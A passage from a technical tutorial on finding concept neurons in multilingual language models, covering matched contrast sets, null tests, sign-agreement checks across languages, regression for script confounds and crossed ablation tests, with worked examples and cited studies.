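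| Honest | Tom saw the cat break the cup. Tom told Anna that the cat broke it. | 小王看见猫打碎了杯子。小王告诉小李，是猫打碎的。 |

The full set also includes each text with the dog and the cat exchanged. Every word then occurs equally often, in the same place, in deceptive and honest texts. Suppose a neuron's activation at the last token is simply a response $u$ to the animal in the first sentence plus a response $v$ to the animal in the second. Its two averages are

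$$\text{deceptive: } \tfrac{1}{2}(u_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{cat}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_{\text{cat}} + v_{\text{dog}})$$

$$\text{honest: } \tfrac{1}{2}(u_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{dog}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_{\text{cat}} + v_{\text{cat}})$$

These contain the same four terms, so the mean difference is zero. The contrast therefore excludes neurons that respond to cats, to Chinese characters or to the final full stop. The average number of tokens is also the same in both groups.

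The one remaining difference is that the honest texts name the same animal twice and the deceptive texts name two different animals, so a neuron that detects repetition would look like a deception neuron. Repeating the contrast in Chinese wouldn't help, because the Chinese texts have the same pattern. The researcher could add versions in which Tom didn't see the dog break the cup and may be mistaken. A deception neuron should distinguish matching from mismatched animals much more strongly when Tom saw what happened than when he didn't.

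*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) looks for concepts that a model shares between English and Mandarin. To allow for this kind of problem, it has a language model classify each shared concept as semantic, syntactic or mixed. The syntactic class includes punctuation, spelling, word fragments and position in the sentence, any of which can recur in both languages.

Texts from a corpus need more checks than texts from a template. Two groups of Chinese texts can differ in all of the following ways:

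| Property | Possible difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Full-width marks (，。？) or the narrower Latin ones (, . ?) | Convert to one form and compare counts |
| Numbers | 3, full-width ３ or the character 三 | Use one form throughout |
| Loanwords | 咖啡 (coffee) is all characters, but 卡拉OK (karaoke) is partly Latin | Balance or replace them |
| Embedded English | Brand names and abbreviations such as AI | Compare the share of texts with any Latin letters |
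| Character forms | Simplified 猫 or traditional 貓 (cat) | Convert to one form |
| Names | Chinese names or transcribed foreign ones, such as 汤姆 (Tom) | Draw both groups from one list |

Even small imbalances matter, as the earlier arithmetic shows. A quick overall check is to train a linear classifier to predict each text's group from its character counts alone. If it does better than chance on new texts, the groups still differ in their characters. That may be unavoidable when the concept has its own vocabulary, but the researcher should at least know which characters differ.

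### Declaring and drawing the inputs

In a November 2026 study of Python code, Wilam controlled the inputs more explicitly than any of the other researchers discussed so far. The model was OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 MLP neurons. Wilam wrote down every property that could vary around a programming construct, such as names, nesting and neighbouring statements, and measured how often each value occurs in 253,398 real Python files. A program then generated prompts at those rates and logged every choice. For the *for* loop, the three sets of prompts were:

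| Set | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | The word *for* opening a loop | Shows the response to the loop |
| B | The word *for* in a comment, a string, a name or another grammatical role, with neighbouring statements meant to match set A | Shows the response to the word alone |
| C | Ordinary code, with no chosen construct | Shows each neuron's usual level and spread |

For each neuron, let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of its activation in set C, at the same kind of token and in the same fifth of the prompt. Wilam rescales each activation $a$ and takes the mean difference between sets A and B:

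$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} \qquad \text{profile} = \bar{z}_A - \bar{z}_B$$

A value of 2 means that the neuron's response to the loop is two of its usual standard deviations higher than its response to the word alone. The list of these values for all neurons is the construct's *profile*.

Sets A and B each contained 720 prompts per construct, built from eight basic shapes. Wilam drew both sets twice, using the same shapes with new surroundings, to see how much the profile changes by chance. The distance between the two profiles is

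$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. Across 188 constructs the median similarity was 0.986, which gives a distance of about 0.17. This understates the noise, because both draws used the same eight shapes. High agreement between draws also isn't enough on its own, since an untrained copy of the model with random weights scored about 0.71.

With only 56 of the 720 prompts, the typical profile had a similarity of 0.99 to the full one. But changing the mix of surroundings moved the typical profile 2.34 times as far as a fresh draw did, so a profile is valid only for the mix that produced it. Prompt length strongly affected some constructs. For *with* and *for*, about half of the neurons' readings changed when Wilam lengthened the prompts, although part of this came from how the method rescales activations by position.

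Wilam compared the 5% of neurons with the highest values for the word *for* in a loop with the top 5% for the same word in a comprehension, a compact way to build a list. The two sets overlapped by about 0.26, compared with 0.05 by chance and 0.87 for two draws of the loop prompts. The control for the word itself was therefore important, because a contrast between code with and without *for* would have mixed the two sets.

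Wilam also tested whether the selected neurons affect the model's predictions by setting them to zero. At positions where the grammar determines the next token, this raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size. The difference was in this direction for 14 of the 16 constructs tested.

### Two nulls, and what they can detect

A *null* is the result the same calculation gives when there is no real contrast. Wilam used two, and would not have interpreted a profile that failed either one. The shuffled-label null is the safeguard described earlier. The split-half null treats two halves of the same set as concept and control. Wilam calculated each null 20 times per construct and compared the overall size of the real profile with the 95th percentile of the null results.

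For all 31 constructs tested, the real profile exceeded both thresholds. It was typically 10.7 times the shuffled-label threshold and 12.8 times the split-half threshold, and never less than about six times either one. Random variation between prompts therefore does not explain these profiles.

Neither the split-half null nor shuffling can detect a confound. If every deceptive text were in Chinese and every honest one in English, two halves of the deceptive set would both be in Chinese, so the split-half null would contain no script difference. The real contrast would exceed it by a wide margin because of the script. The nulls are useful only after the researcher has matched the groups.

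Wilam expects the three sets, the second draw and the checks to carry over to natural language. A researcher would need a list of concepts, a way to tag each word's role, a reference corpus and a suitable position for the reading. Set B is the difficult part. For a concept tied to an ambiguous word, such as *bank*, it could use the word in its other sense. Deception has no such word, so the control has to match whole sentences, as the texts about the dog and the cat do.

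A multilingual study should also use a separate set C for each language. Pooling languages would add the difference in a neuron's activity between them to its usual spread $\sigma$. A neuron that is much more active in Chinese than in English would then get too low a score for any concept it responds to within Chinese.

### An early test with shorter words

Matching language and script doesn't ensure that a neuron responds to a concept rather than to the particular words in the texts. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, provide an early check on this. They looked for neurons that help a model choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "the manager observes" and "the managers observe". They changed the subject's number, copied one neuron's new activation into the model's run on the original sentence, and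 measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the other verb form. For each sentence structure, they kept the 30 neurons with the largest effects.

Their method required each subject and verb to be a single token, which excluded many of the original words, so they made a second set with shorter, more common words, such as *cats* and *see* in place of *managers* and *observe*. If the neurons respond to grammatical agreement, the method should select nearly the same ones with both sets.

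The pattern of effects across layers hardly changed, except in one layer of a French model. This is weak evidence, since different neurons in the same layer could produce the same pattern. The lists of neurons are more informative. They overlapped substantially but not completely, and the overlap was greater in XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts text from left to right, than in multilingual BERT. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that particular words may account for a notable part of the overlap in their main results, or that the neurons may respond to both words and grammar. A second sample of sentences with the original words would show how much of the difference between the lists is noise.

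Another comparison more strongly supports their view that the neurons are not just tracking words. They looked for neurons that link common word pairs, such as *police officer*, and plausible ones, such as *red apple*. Almost none of these neurons were also agreement neurons.

### Spanish as a control for Hindi

Some researchers try to rule out a script confound by repeating the method on a language that shares English's script. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this with Spanish in *Neural FOXP2*, which aims to make Llama-3-8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They compared prompts with the same meaning in English and in the target language. They then selected as "language neurons" the SAE features that were more active in the target language and that made its tokens more likely when increased.

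To measure the effect of editing the features, they summed the probabilities of target-language tokens over the first three steps of the answer, subtracted the same sum for English tokens, and averaged the result. They also used a program that identifies the language of a text.

| | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Probability difference before the edit | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| After editing the selected features | 0.30 | 0.30 |
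| After editing as many random features | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| Language-identifier score before the edit | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| After editing the selected features | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The Hindi features may only switch the output to Devanagari. Saha and colleagues respond that the method works equally well for Spanish, where a method that could only detect script would fail because Spanish and English share the same script.

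This is a good argument that the method can find features for a language when script gives no help. But it doesn't clear the Hindi features, because the method selects a separate set for each language. A Spanish feature's score contains only a language effect, while a Hindi feature's score contains a language effect and a script effect added together:

$$\text{Spanish: } \Delta = b_{\text{language}} \qquad \text{Hindi: } \Delta = b_{\text{language}} + b_{\text{script}}$$

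A large value in the first equation does not show how much each term in the second contributes. The method may find whatever best separates the target language from English, which could be vocabulary for Spanish and script for Hindi.

The measurements don't distinguish these possibilities either. Saha and colleagues count a token as Hindi if at least about 60% of its letters are Devanagari, so any edit that switches the script to Devanagari raises the score, even if the output is Marathi or Nepali. A language identifier can also rely heavily on Devanagari. Saha and colleagues report that the Hindi edit barely increased the probability of Spanish, but an edit that changed only the script wouldn't increase it either. Such edits are possible, since Gurgurov and colleagues changed the script of a closely related model's answers while mostly keeping their meaning.

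Saha and colleagues concede that Hindi alone cannot rule out the confound. They excluded Hindi in Latin letters from their evaluation and left testing it to future work. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* found that romanization changed most of the Hindi list. Marathi would allow the opposite test, because it is a different language in the same script. Features for Hindi should stay active on naturally romanized Hindi and be much less active on Marathi, while script features should do the reverse.

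### Where matching falls short

Some concepts exist only in certain languages. Mandarin verbs don't change with the number of the subject, so the agreement sentences of Mueller and colleagues have no Chinese version. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) gives this lack of inflection as the reason CLiMP, a Chinese collection based on translated vocabulary from *BLiMP*, covers fewer phenomena. Chinese, in turn, places a classifier between a number and a noun, and the choice of classifier depends on the noun. *SLING* (2022) tests this by replacing a correct classifier with one that doesn't fit. A researcher can match such texts within Chinese but can't repeat the contrast in English. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) points out that even within one language, some constructions have no close counterpart to serve as a control.

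Translation makes it easier to repeat a contrast in another language, but it can change how formal or common the words are. A Chinese translation of an English text about a lie could use the everyday verb 撒谎 ("to lie") or the weightier 欺骗 ("to deceive"). If the translator chooses formal words for the deceptive texts and everyday ones for the honest texts, formality becomes a confound in Chinese even though the English groups were well matched. Speakers of the target language should therefore compare the two translated groups with each other as well as with the originals.

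Neurons found with a contrast set in one language may work only in that language. Mueller and colleagues found that most agreement neurons were specific to one language, even between languages as similar as English and French. Brinkmann and colleagues found much more sharing between languages, but they studied SAE features, which can combine neurons that respond to the same concept in different languages. To find neurons that work across languages, a researcher needs the repeats in step 4 and can then compare the sign of each neuron's effect across those repeats.

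### Regressing script out

If a corpus already exists and rewriting it is impractical, a researcher can try to remove the effect of script by regression. For each neuron, this means fitting

$$a_i = b_0 + b_c\,C_i + b_s\,S_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $C_i$ and $S_i$ mark the concept and Chinese characters, as before, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation in text $i$. The estimate of $b_c$ compares concept and control texts within each script and averages the results. In the earlier example where 10% of the concept texts and none of the controls were in Chinese, a pure script neuron with a $b_s$ of 5 had a mean difference of 0.5. Regression would give it an expected concept effect of zero.

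The estimate becomes less precise as concept and script become harder to separate. If $r$ is the correlation between $C$ and $S$, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1/(1 - r^2)$. With groups of equal size and the same amount of noise in every text, that is also how many times more texts the researcher needs:

| Concept texts in Chinese | Control texts in Chinese | $r^2$ | Texts needed, relative to balanced groups |
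|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | No number is enough |

In the last row, $C$ and $S$ are identical, so the regression can't divide the effect between them. Some software will still print a number, but it depends on an arbitrary choice by the program.

Partial overlap can also mislead. If 10% of the concept texts are in Chinese and none of the controls are, the Chinese texts have no controls to be compared with, so deleting the Chinese texts would leave the regression's estimate of $b_c$ exactly the same. The estimate applies only to the texts in Latin letters, but the researcher may report it as an effect in both languages.

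Wilam met the same problem when trying to correct the unmatched neighbouring statements by re-weighting set B. For *while*, every control prompt in set B contained a comparison, such as *x < 3*, but only 69% of the prompts in set A did, so no weighting of set B could match set A. Where re-weighting worked, it relied on only a fifth to a third of the prompts and made the lists of neurons less repeatable. Wilam therefore kept the original profiles and reported the imbalance as a limitation.

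Regression also removes only the script effects that the script variable records. If $S$ is 0 for an English article that contains one Chinese name, and the researcher uses each neuron's highest activation in the text, the response to that name stays in the data. If the concept's effect differs between scripts, the equation also needs the interaction term $b_{cs}$, which can be estimated only with concept and control texts in both scripts. Matching avoids most of these assumptions, and regression is more useful for removing small imbalances that remain after matching. Neither method can separate a concept from a language if the concept occurs only in that language.

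## Checking that a neuron's effect keeps its sign across languages

Repeating a contrast in several languages gives each neuron one mean difference per language. A simple rule for combining these is the *sign-agreement check*, which keeps a neuron only if its mean differences are all positive or all negative. A deception neuron should be more active on deceptive text in English, Hindi and Chinese, or less active in all three. A neuron that is more active on deceptive text in English but less active in Chinese fails the check.

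Let $\Delta_j^{(l)}$ be neuron $j$'s mean difference in contrast $l$, and let there be $L$ contrasts. The procedure is:

1. Compute $\Delta_j^{(l)}$ separately in each contrast.
2. Keep the neuron if the signs all agree, that is, if $\left|\sum_l \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_j^{(l)})\right| = L$.
3. Drop it if any of its mean differences is smaller than a chosen number of standard errors.
4. Repeat on held-out texts, and keep the neuron only if it passes again with the same sign.

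The sign to check is that of the difference in mean activation between deceptive and honest text, not that of the activation itself. A neuron whose average rises from −0.2 on honest text to −0.1 on deceptive text has a positive mean difference, even if its activation never exceeds zero. The check also needs a score that shows the direction of the effect. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) selects language neurons by correlation ratio, which would not work here because it measures how much of a neuron's variation the labels explain, regardless of whether its activation rises or falls.

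### Similar methods in the literature

The closest published method to a sign-agreement check (not a standard name) is in *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026). *SEDATE* looked for neurons that respond to aggressive text in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. In each language, it compared how often a neuron's activation exceeds zero on aggressive and on harmless texts, and selected the neurons most skewed toward the aggressive ones. It then kept only the neurons selected in all seven languages.

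This rule is stricter than sign agreement because it requires a neuron to have a strong preference in every language, not just a preference in the same direction. It also excludes neurons that become less active on aggression.

Other methods check for consistency but ignore sign. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) defines language-shared neurons as those important in every language. *What, Where, and How* (2026) looks for neurons that are active on a Python *for* loop whether it runs over a list, dictionary or range. It counts a neuron as active if its absolute activation exceeds 0.5, so a neuron at +1 in one context and −1 in another would pass.

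There seem to be no published error rates for the sign-agreement check. The rates below follow from the earlier algebra and some simple assumptions about noise.

### Why the check works best with a reversed contrast

If a neuron has no interaction, its expected mean difference is $b_c + b_s$ in the fully confounded contrast and $b_c - b_s$ in the reversed one. A pure script neuron has $b_c = 0$, so its expected difference changes sign from $+b_s$ to $-b_s$, and it fails the check.

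Two numbers have the same sign when their product is positive, and here

$$(b_c + b_s)(b_c - b_s) = b_c^2 - b_s^2$$

Apart from noise, the check therefore keeps a neuron exactly when its concept effect is larger in magnitude than its script effect.

With matched contrasts, the script neuron's expected mean difference is zero in every language. The measured value will still be slightly above or below zero by chance, so the neuron passes the sign check on two matched contrasts half the time. Matching protects against script by making the neuron's score small, and the sign check adds nothing to that protection.

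Brinkmann and colleagues point out that the same noun often has different genders in different languages. In French, the sun is masculine and the moon feminine, while in German the reverse is true. If a researcher used these two nouns to look for gender neurons, a neuron that activates on words for the moon would seem to respond to feminine nouns in French and masculine ones in German, so the check would correctly reject it.

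### How often a neuron passes by chance

Take a neuron that responds to neither the concept nor any confound. In each contrast its mean difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the contrasts are independent, the probability of $L$ positive signs is $2^{-L}$, and the probability of $L$ negative signs is the same. The neuron therefore passes with probability

$$2 \times 2^{-L} = 2^{1-L}$$

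With four contrasts this is 1/8, so 57,344 of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would pass even if none responded to the concept.

Using more contrasts reduces this number but also rejects more real concept neurons. The last two columns of the table are for a hypothetical neuron whose true effect is the same in every contrast, either one or two standard errors of a mean difference.

| Independent contrasts | Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that pass by chance | Chance of keeping a neuron with an effect of 1 standard error | Chance of keeping one with an effect of 2 standard errors |
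|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 229,376 | 73% | 96% |
| 4 | 57,344 | 50% | 91% |
| 7 | 7,168 | 30% | 85% |
| 10 | 896 | 18% | 79% |

Even with ten languages, the sign check alone would return several hundred neurons from a model with no concept neurons. In a model that has concept neurons, it would miss more than four fifths of the weaker ones.

A size threshold reduces false passes more than extra languages do. If noise is normally distributed and every mean difference has to exceed $t$ standard errors in the same direction, the chance of a false pass is $2(1 - \Phi(t))^L$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $L$ is the number of contrasts. With four contrasts, about 73 of the 57,344 neurons would pass a threshold of one standard error by chance, and fewer than one would pass a threshold of two.

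Held-out texts also help, but less than one might expect. A neuron that passed by chance has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the same four signs again, so without a threshold, about 3,600 of the 57,344 would pass a second round. With a threshold of one standard error in both rounds, the expected number of neurons that pass both by chance falls below one.

### A confound that points the same way every time

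The check can't detect a confound that has the same direction in every contrast. Suppose a researcher compares deceptive texts in Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish with honest texts in English. All four contrasts use English only for the controls, so a neuron that is less active on English than on the other languages would have four positive mean differences and pass the check.

Real models contain such neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found 188 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that separate English from six other languages. Their average activation was 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in the other languages. The researcher could expose these neurons by adding one contrast between deceptive English texts and honest Chinese ones.

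Basu and colleagues took their aggressive texts from an existing collection of harmful questions, had a language model write the harmless ones, and then machine-translated both sets. Any difference between the two sources that survives translation, such as length or subject matter, could confound the comparison in all seven languages.

The neurons that Basu and colleagues studied seem to respond partly to violent or criminal topics, and not only to aggression. Their method monitors the neurons while the model writes and intervenes when activity is high. It barely changed scores on reading comprehension or mathematics, but in three of seven models it lowered a standard measure of summary quality by 4 to 5 points on news articles. Basu and colleagues explain that articles about violence or crime can activate the neurons even though summarizing such articles is harmless.

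The method also made answers safer in four more languages, but those tests used translations of the same harmful questions. Results on four other datasets are better evidence that the method works more widely. But they don't isolate the neurons' effect, because the method also shifts the model's whole internal state towards its average on harmless text, and Basu and colleagues did not try it with randomly chosen neurons.

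### A real concept neuron that the check rejects

The check can also make the opposite error and reject a neuron that responds to both concept and script. The invented mixed neuron from earlier has mean differences of 2.5 in the fully confounded contrast and −1.5 in the reversed one, so it fails the check even though the concept raises its activation in both scripts. More data would make the rejection more certain.

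A researcher who has both contrasts can avoid this loss by averaging the two mean differences. The average is (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5, which is the neuron's true concept effect. For a pure script neuron the average is zero, so averaging separates two neurons that the sign check treats alike. The sign check is still useful for finding neurons that respond more strongly to the concept than to script, which a monitor needs if it runs on mixed-language text.

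### Contrasts that share their errors

The $2^{1-L}$ formula assumes that chance errors in one language are unrelated to those in another. This is unlikely when all the texts are translations of one English set. If the English deception texts happen to mention hospitals more often than the controls do, the Hindi and Chinese translations will too, and a neuron that responds to hospitals will have the same sign in all three languages.

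The size of the problem is easy to work out in one case. Suppose half of the error variance in each mean difference comes from the shared originals and half is specific to the language. The error in contrast $l$ is then proportional to $Z_0 + Z_l$, where $Z_0$ is the shared part and all the $Z$s are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Every contrast is positive when each $Z_l$ exceeds $-Z_0$. Since $-Z_0$ has the same distribution as the others, this amounts to asking how often one particular number is the smallest of $L + 1$, and the answer is $1/(L+1)$. The all-negative case is equally likely, so the neuron passes with probability

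$$\frac{2}{L+1}$$

| Contrasts | Chance of passing, independent errors | Chance of passing, half the variance shared | Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that pass, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 2/5 | about 183,500 |
| 7 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 114,688 |

Going from four to seven languages now removes little more than a third of the false passes instead of seven eighths.

The errors would be closer to independent if native speakers wrote separate texts in each language. If only translations are available, the researcher can estimate the chance level by shuffling the concept and control labels, always giving a sentence and all its translations the same new label. The number of neurons that pass after shuffling then includes the effect of shared errors. Like any test that shuffles labels, this one can't detect a confound.

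### Concept neurons during training

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) tracked how often real concept neurons keep their role across languages during the training of BLOOM, an openly available family of multilingual models. They used 200 concepts, each a single dictionary sense such as *earthquake* or *joy*. For each concept, they had 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't. They machine-translated the sentences into the other languages and computed every MLP neuron's average precision for each concept in each language. If the same neurons respond to *earthquake* in Spanish and Hindi, the neurons' scores for that concept in the two languages should be correlated.

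In BLOOM-560M, the correlation between languages was weak after 1,000 training steps and much stronger after 400,000, with most of the increase in the first 100,000 steps. By the end, any two languages shared about 83 of their top 500 neurons for a concept, whereas two random lists of 500 neurons from this model would share two or three.

All the translations come from the same English sentences, which inflates these figures. But Riemenschneider and Frank used the same sentences at every stage of training, so shared sentences alone can't explain why the correlation rose. During training, the model must have either learned concepts that hold across languages or become better at detecting other things the translations share, such as names and topics.

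Script still matters in the trained model. Scores were more similar between languages that share a script, such as Hindi and Marathi or Assamese and Bengali, and differed markedly between languages written in Latin letters and the rest. Each contrast compared two groups of sentences in the same language and script, so responding to script alone would not raise a neuron's score. The pattern therefore suggests that which neurons respond to a concept depends partly on how the language is written. Shared vocabulary is one possible cause; for example, the word for "earthquake" is भूकंप in both Hindi and Marathi.

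Script isn't the only influence. The Dravidian languages Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu had similar scores although each has its own script. In a smaller model that Riemenschneider and Frank trained, Germanic and Romance languages were more like each other than like the Bantoid languages, such as Swahili and Zulu, although all use Latin letters.

Most of the shared neurons were in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Many of the top neurons for a concept were in the first few layers, but few of those were shared, probably because they respond to particular words or word fragments. Researchers therefore have more reason to test a concept neuron in a second language if it is in an early layer.

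Riemenschneider and Frank also set the top 500 Spanish neurons for a concept to their usual values on Spanish texts about it, then let the model write without a prompt. The model at 10,000 training steps wrote mainly in Spanish. At 400,000 steps it wrote mostly in English, and their examples suggest that the text often still related to the concept. The contrast that selected these neurons was matched in language, yet setting them early in training still produced Spanish. At that stage they were probably tied to Spanish words, which would make them real concept neurons that work in only one language.

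None of this directly tests sign. Average precision measures association in only one direction, and many individual neurons can change sign between languages even when the correlation over the whole model is high.

### Grammatical features shared between languages

The evidence is stronger for grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues found that up to half of the most influential SAE features for a grammatical concept were shared between languages. They got similar results in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, whose training was designed to cover 23 languages. A model apparently doesn't need balanced multilingual data to develop shared grammatical features.

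They then tested whether their classifiers for grammatical concepts depend on the shared features. In Llama-3-8B, ablating every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a small group of features accounts for most of the effect.

A feature can influence a model's output in two languages but push it in opposite directions, so finding the same influential feature in both doesn't prove that its signs agree. Brinkmann and colleagues came closer to testing this by setting one feature, such as the one for plural, to an extreme value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often, but not always, changed the grammar of the translation as intended, for example from singular to plural. The value needed adjusting for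 each concept and language.

Features for different grammatical values overlapped by 14% on average. Those for singular and masculine overlapped by 41%, because many languages mark number and gender in the same word ending. A feature for masculine singular endings could therefore pass a sign check for "singular" in several languages. Some categories also have no counterpart in other languages. Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, so a contrast for one of the extra cases has no German equivalent.

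Requiring consistency can also improve a list of language neurons. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, the neurons that LAPE selected in both native and romanized text were most closely related to linguistic properties.

### Neurons that go down instead of up

A method can miss sign reversals if it only counts how often a neuron's activation is above zero. For example, a hypothetical neuron might be above zero on 5% of English tokens and on 90% of tokens in each of six other languages. Its low activation on English tokens identifies English very well, but its LAPE is 1.83, close to the seven-language maximum of 1.95, because it is above zero equally often in the other six languages.

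*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows that many English neurons behave somewhat like this. Its method also takes negative activations into account. In three models, 63 to 72% of the neurons it selected for English had a negative average activation on English text. For other languages, the share never exceeded 9%.

These neurons affect what the model does. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of the 188 neurons from the newer method with the average from other languages raised the model's surprisal on English by 1.47 nats per token. The same replacement for the 61 English neurons found by LAPE raised it by only 0.004. Changing the model's English neurons and those of a target language switched its output from English to that language 75% of the time when the English neurons had a negative average, and 15% of the time when they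 had a positive one.

Basu and colleagues also count activations above zero, so their list of aggression neurons may have the same gap. Using mean differences avoids it.

Some models multiply a neuron's activation by a second weighted sum before the mixing step. If that sum is negative, raising the activation lowers the product. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation is above zero about a quarter of the time and the product about half the time. A neuron could therefore have the same sign across languages on one measure but not the other.

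The product is the better choice, because it determines what the neuron adds to the model's internal state. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a negative value adds the opposite of the neuron's usual output. It describes a neuron that promotes the name "John" only through its negative values, both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Arora and colleagues treat a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate units, and one of their negative units responds to words for "cold" in both German and Spanish. That neuron keeps its sign across the two languages, but a search for high activations would miss it.

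### What a disagreement in sign means

One forum analysis found a feature that was associated with refusal in English but had the opposite association in Japanese. The two main explanations for such a reversal are that the neuron or feature never represented the concept, or that it does represent the concept but works differently in each language.

Only the matched contrasts can distinguish a script neuron from a neuron that responds to the concept in opposite directions across languages. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, both neurons change sign between the confounded and reversed contrasts (the last two columns).

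| What the neuron responds to | Matched in Latin | Matched in Chinese | Fully confounded | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script only | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| The concept, and script more strongly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| The concept, in Latin letters only | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The concept, up in Latin letters and down in Chinese characters | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

If a neuron's effect has different signs in confounded and reversed contrasts, the disagreement is more likely to come from script, because changing the script changes many of a model's language-specific neurons. A reliable disagreement in matched contrasts can't come from a pure script neuron, so a real difference between languages is more plausible.

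Research on grammar gives good reason to take such differences seriously. Most of the agreement neurons that Mueller and colleagues found were specific to one language. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the parts of a model that handle subject-verb agreement in different languages. These parts were much more similar among languages that mark agreement on the verb than between those languages and ones that don't. In the present tense, English marks agreement only in the third person singular, as in *she walks*. In those sentences, the model processed English more like the languages that mark agreement throughout. The model therefore has a real mechanism for agreement, but whether it uses that mechanism depends on the language and the sentence.

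To find out which explanation is right for a particular neuron, a researcher needs several kinds of data:

- *Matched contrasts in each language, with confidence intervals.* If the interval for one language includes zero, the signs may not differ at all.
- *A second set of texts in each language, written independently.* If the Chinese effect changes sign between two Chinese sets, the cause is probably in the texts, such as a difference in formality that came from one translator.
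- *One language in two scripts.* If a neuron's effect has one sign in Serbian Cyrillic and the other in Serbian Latin, its response to the concept depends on script. If the sign is the same in both but differs from English, language or content is the more likely cause.
- *An intervention in each language.* Raising the activation of a neuron that truly reverses should make the model more deceptive in one language and less deceptive in the other. If the neuron only responds to script, raising it may change the script of the output, but it should not change how deceptive the model is in either language.

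## What ablations and audits across many models add

Researchers often test a list of concept neurons by ablating them and checking whether the model gets worse at a task that requires the concept. If it does, the model was using those neurons, but a script confound is still possible. Suppose a list of deception neurons really consists of neurons that respond to Chinese characters. Without them the model would read Chinese less well, so it would get worse at spotting lies in Chinese stories, but also at other tasks in Chinese.

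### Crossing the test language with the test task

To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to test the ablated model on the same concept in another language and on a different task in the same language. With stories like the one about Tom and the broken cup, the full set of tests is a 2×2 table:

| | Did Tom lie? | What broke? |
|---|---|---|
| Story in Chinese | The usual test | Accuracy falls if the neurons help with Chinese in general |
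| Story in English | Accuracy falls if the neurons serve the concept in both languages | Accuracy falls if the ablation damages the model in general |

When both questions are about the same stories, both tasks require reading about the same amount of Chinese. Arithmetic written in digits would be a poor choice for the other task because a model can do it while reading hardly any Chinese.

The next table gives invented accuracy losses, in percentage points, for four kinds of neurons.

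| What the ablated neurons do | Lie question, Chinese | Object question, Chinese | Lie question, English | Object question, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to Chinese characters | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Represent deception in both languages | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Represent deception in Chinese only | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support the model in general | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The loss on the lie question in Chinese is 20 points in all four rows, so this number alone can't distinguish them. A better measure is the loss on the lie question minus the loss on the object question, computed separately in each language. This difference is zero in both languages for the character neurons and 20 points in both for the neurons that represent deception.

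The model's accuracy before ablation also needs to be well above chance. If it starts at 55% on two-choice questions, it can fall by only 5 points before it reaches chance. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* found that ablation can garble the spelling of the Hindi words a model writes, so multiple-choice answers are safer to use than free text. Comparing Chinese with English changes both the language and the script, so testing script alone would require a language written in two scripts, such as Serbian.

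### Studies that run part of the test

None of the studies discussed here fills all four cells for a single concept. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) varied the task but not the language. In five models, they estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the answer on 1,000 examples of a task, such as addition or science questions. They selected the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples, ablated these neurons by setting them to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own neurons, minus the average it loses when they ablate the neurons of the other five tasks.

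The gap was 29.4 percentage points with one method of scoring neurons and 26.8 with another. Ablating attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead produced gaps of only 0.7 and 5.4 points. Individual neurons can therefore matter much more for one task than for others, as the crossed test requires. But the two methods' lists of neurons for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16, so lists of equal length would share about 28% of their neurons. Since such different lists can pass the same ablation test, passing it doesn't show that a list is the right one.

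Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, varied the language. They chose neurons in LLaMA-2-7B by their estimated contribution to the output, set them to zero and compared the results with those for neurons chosen by LAPE and at random. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Neurons set to zero | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
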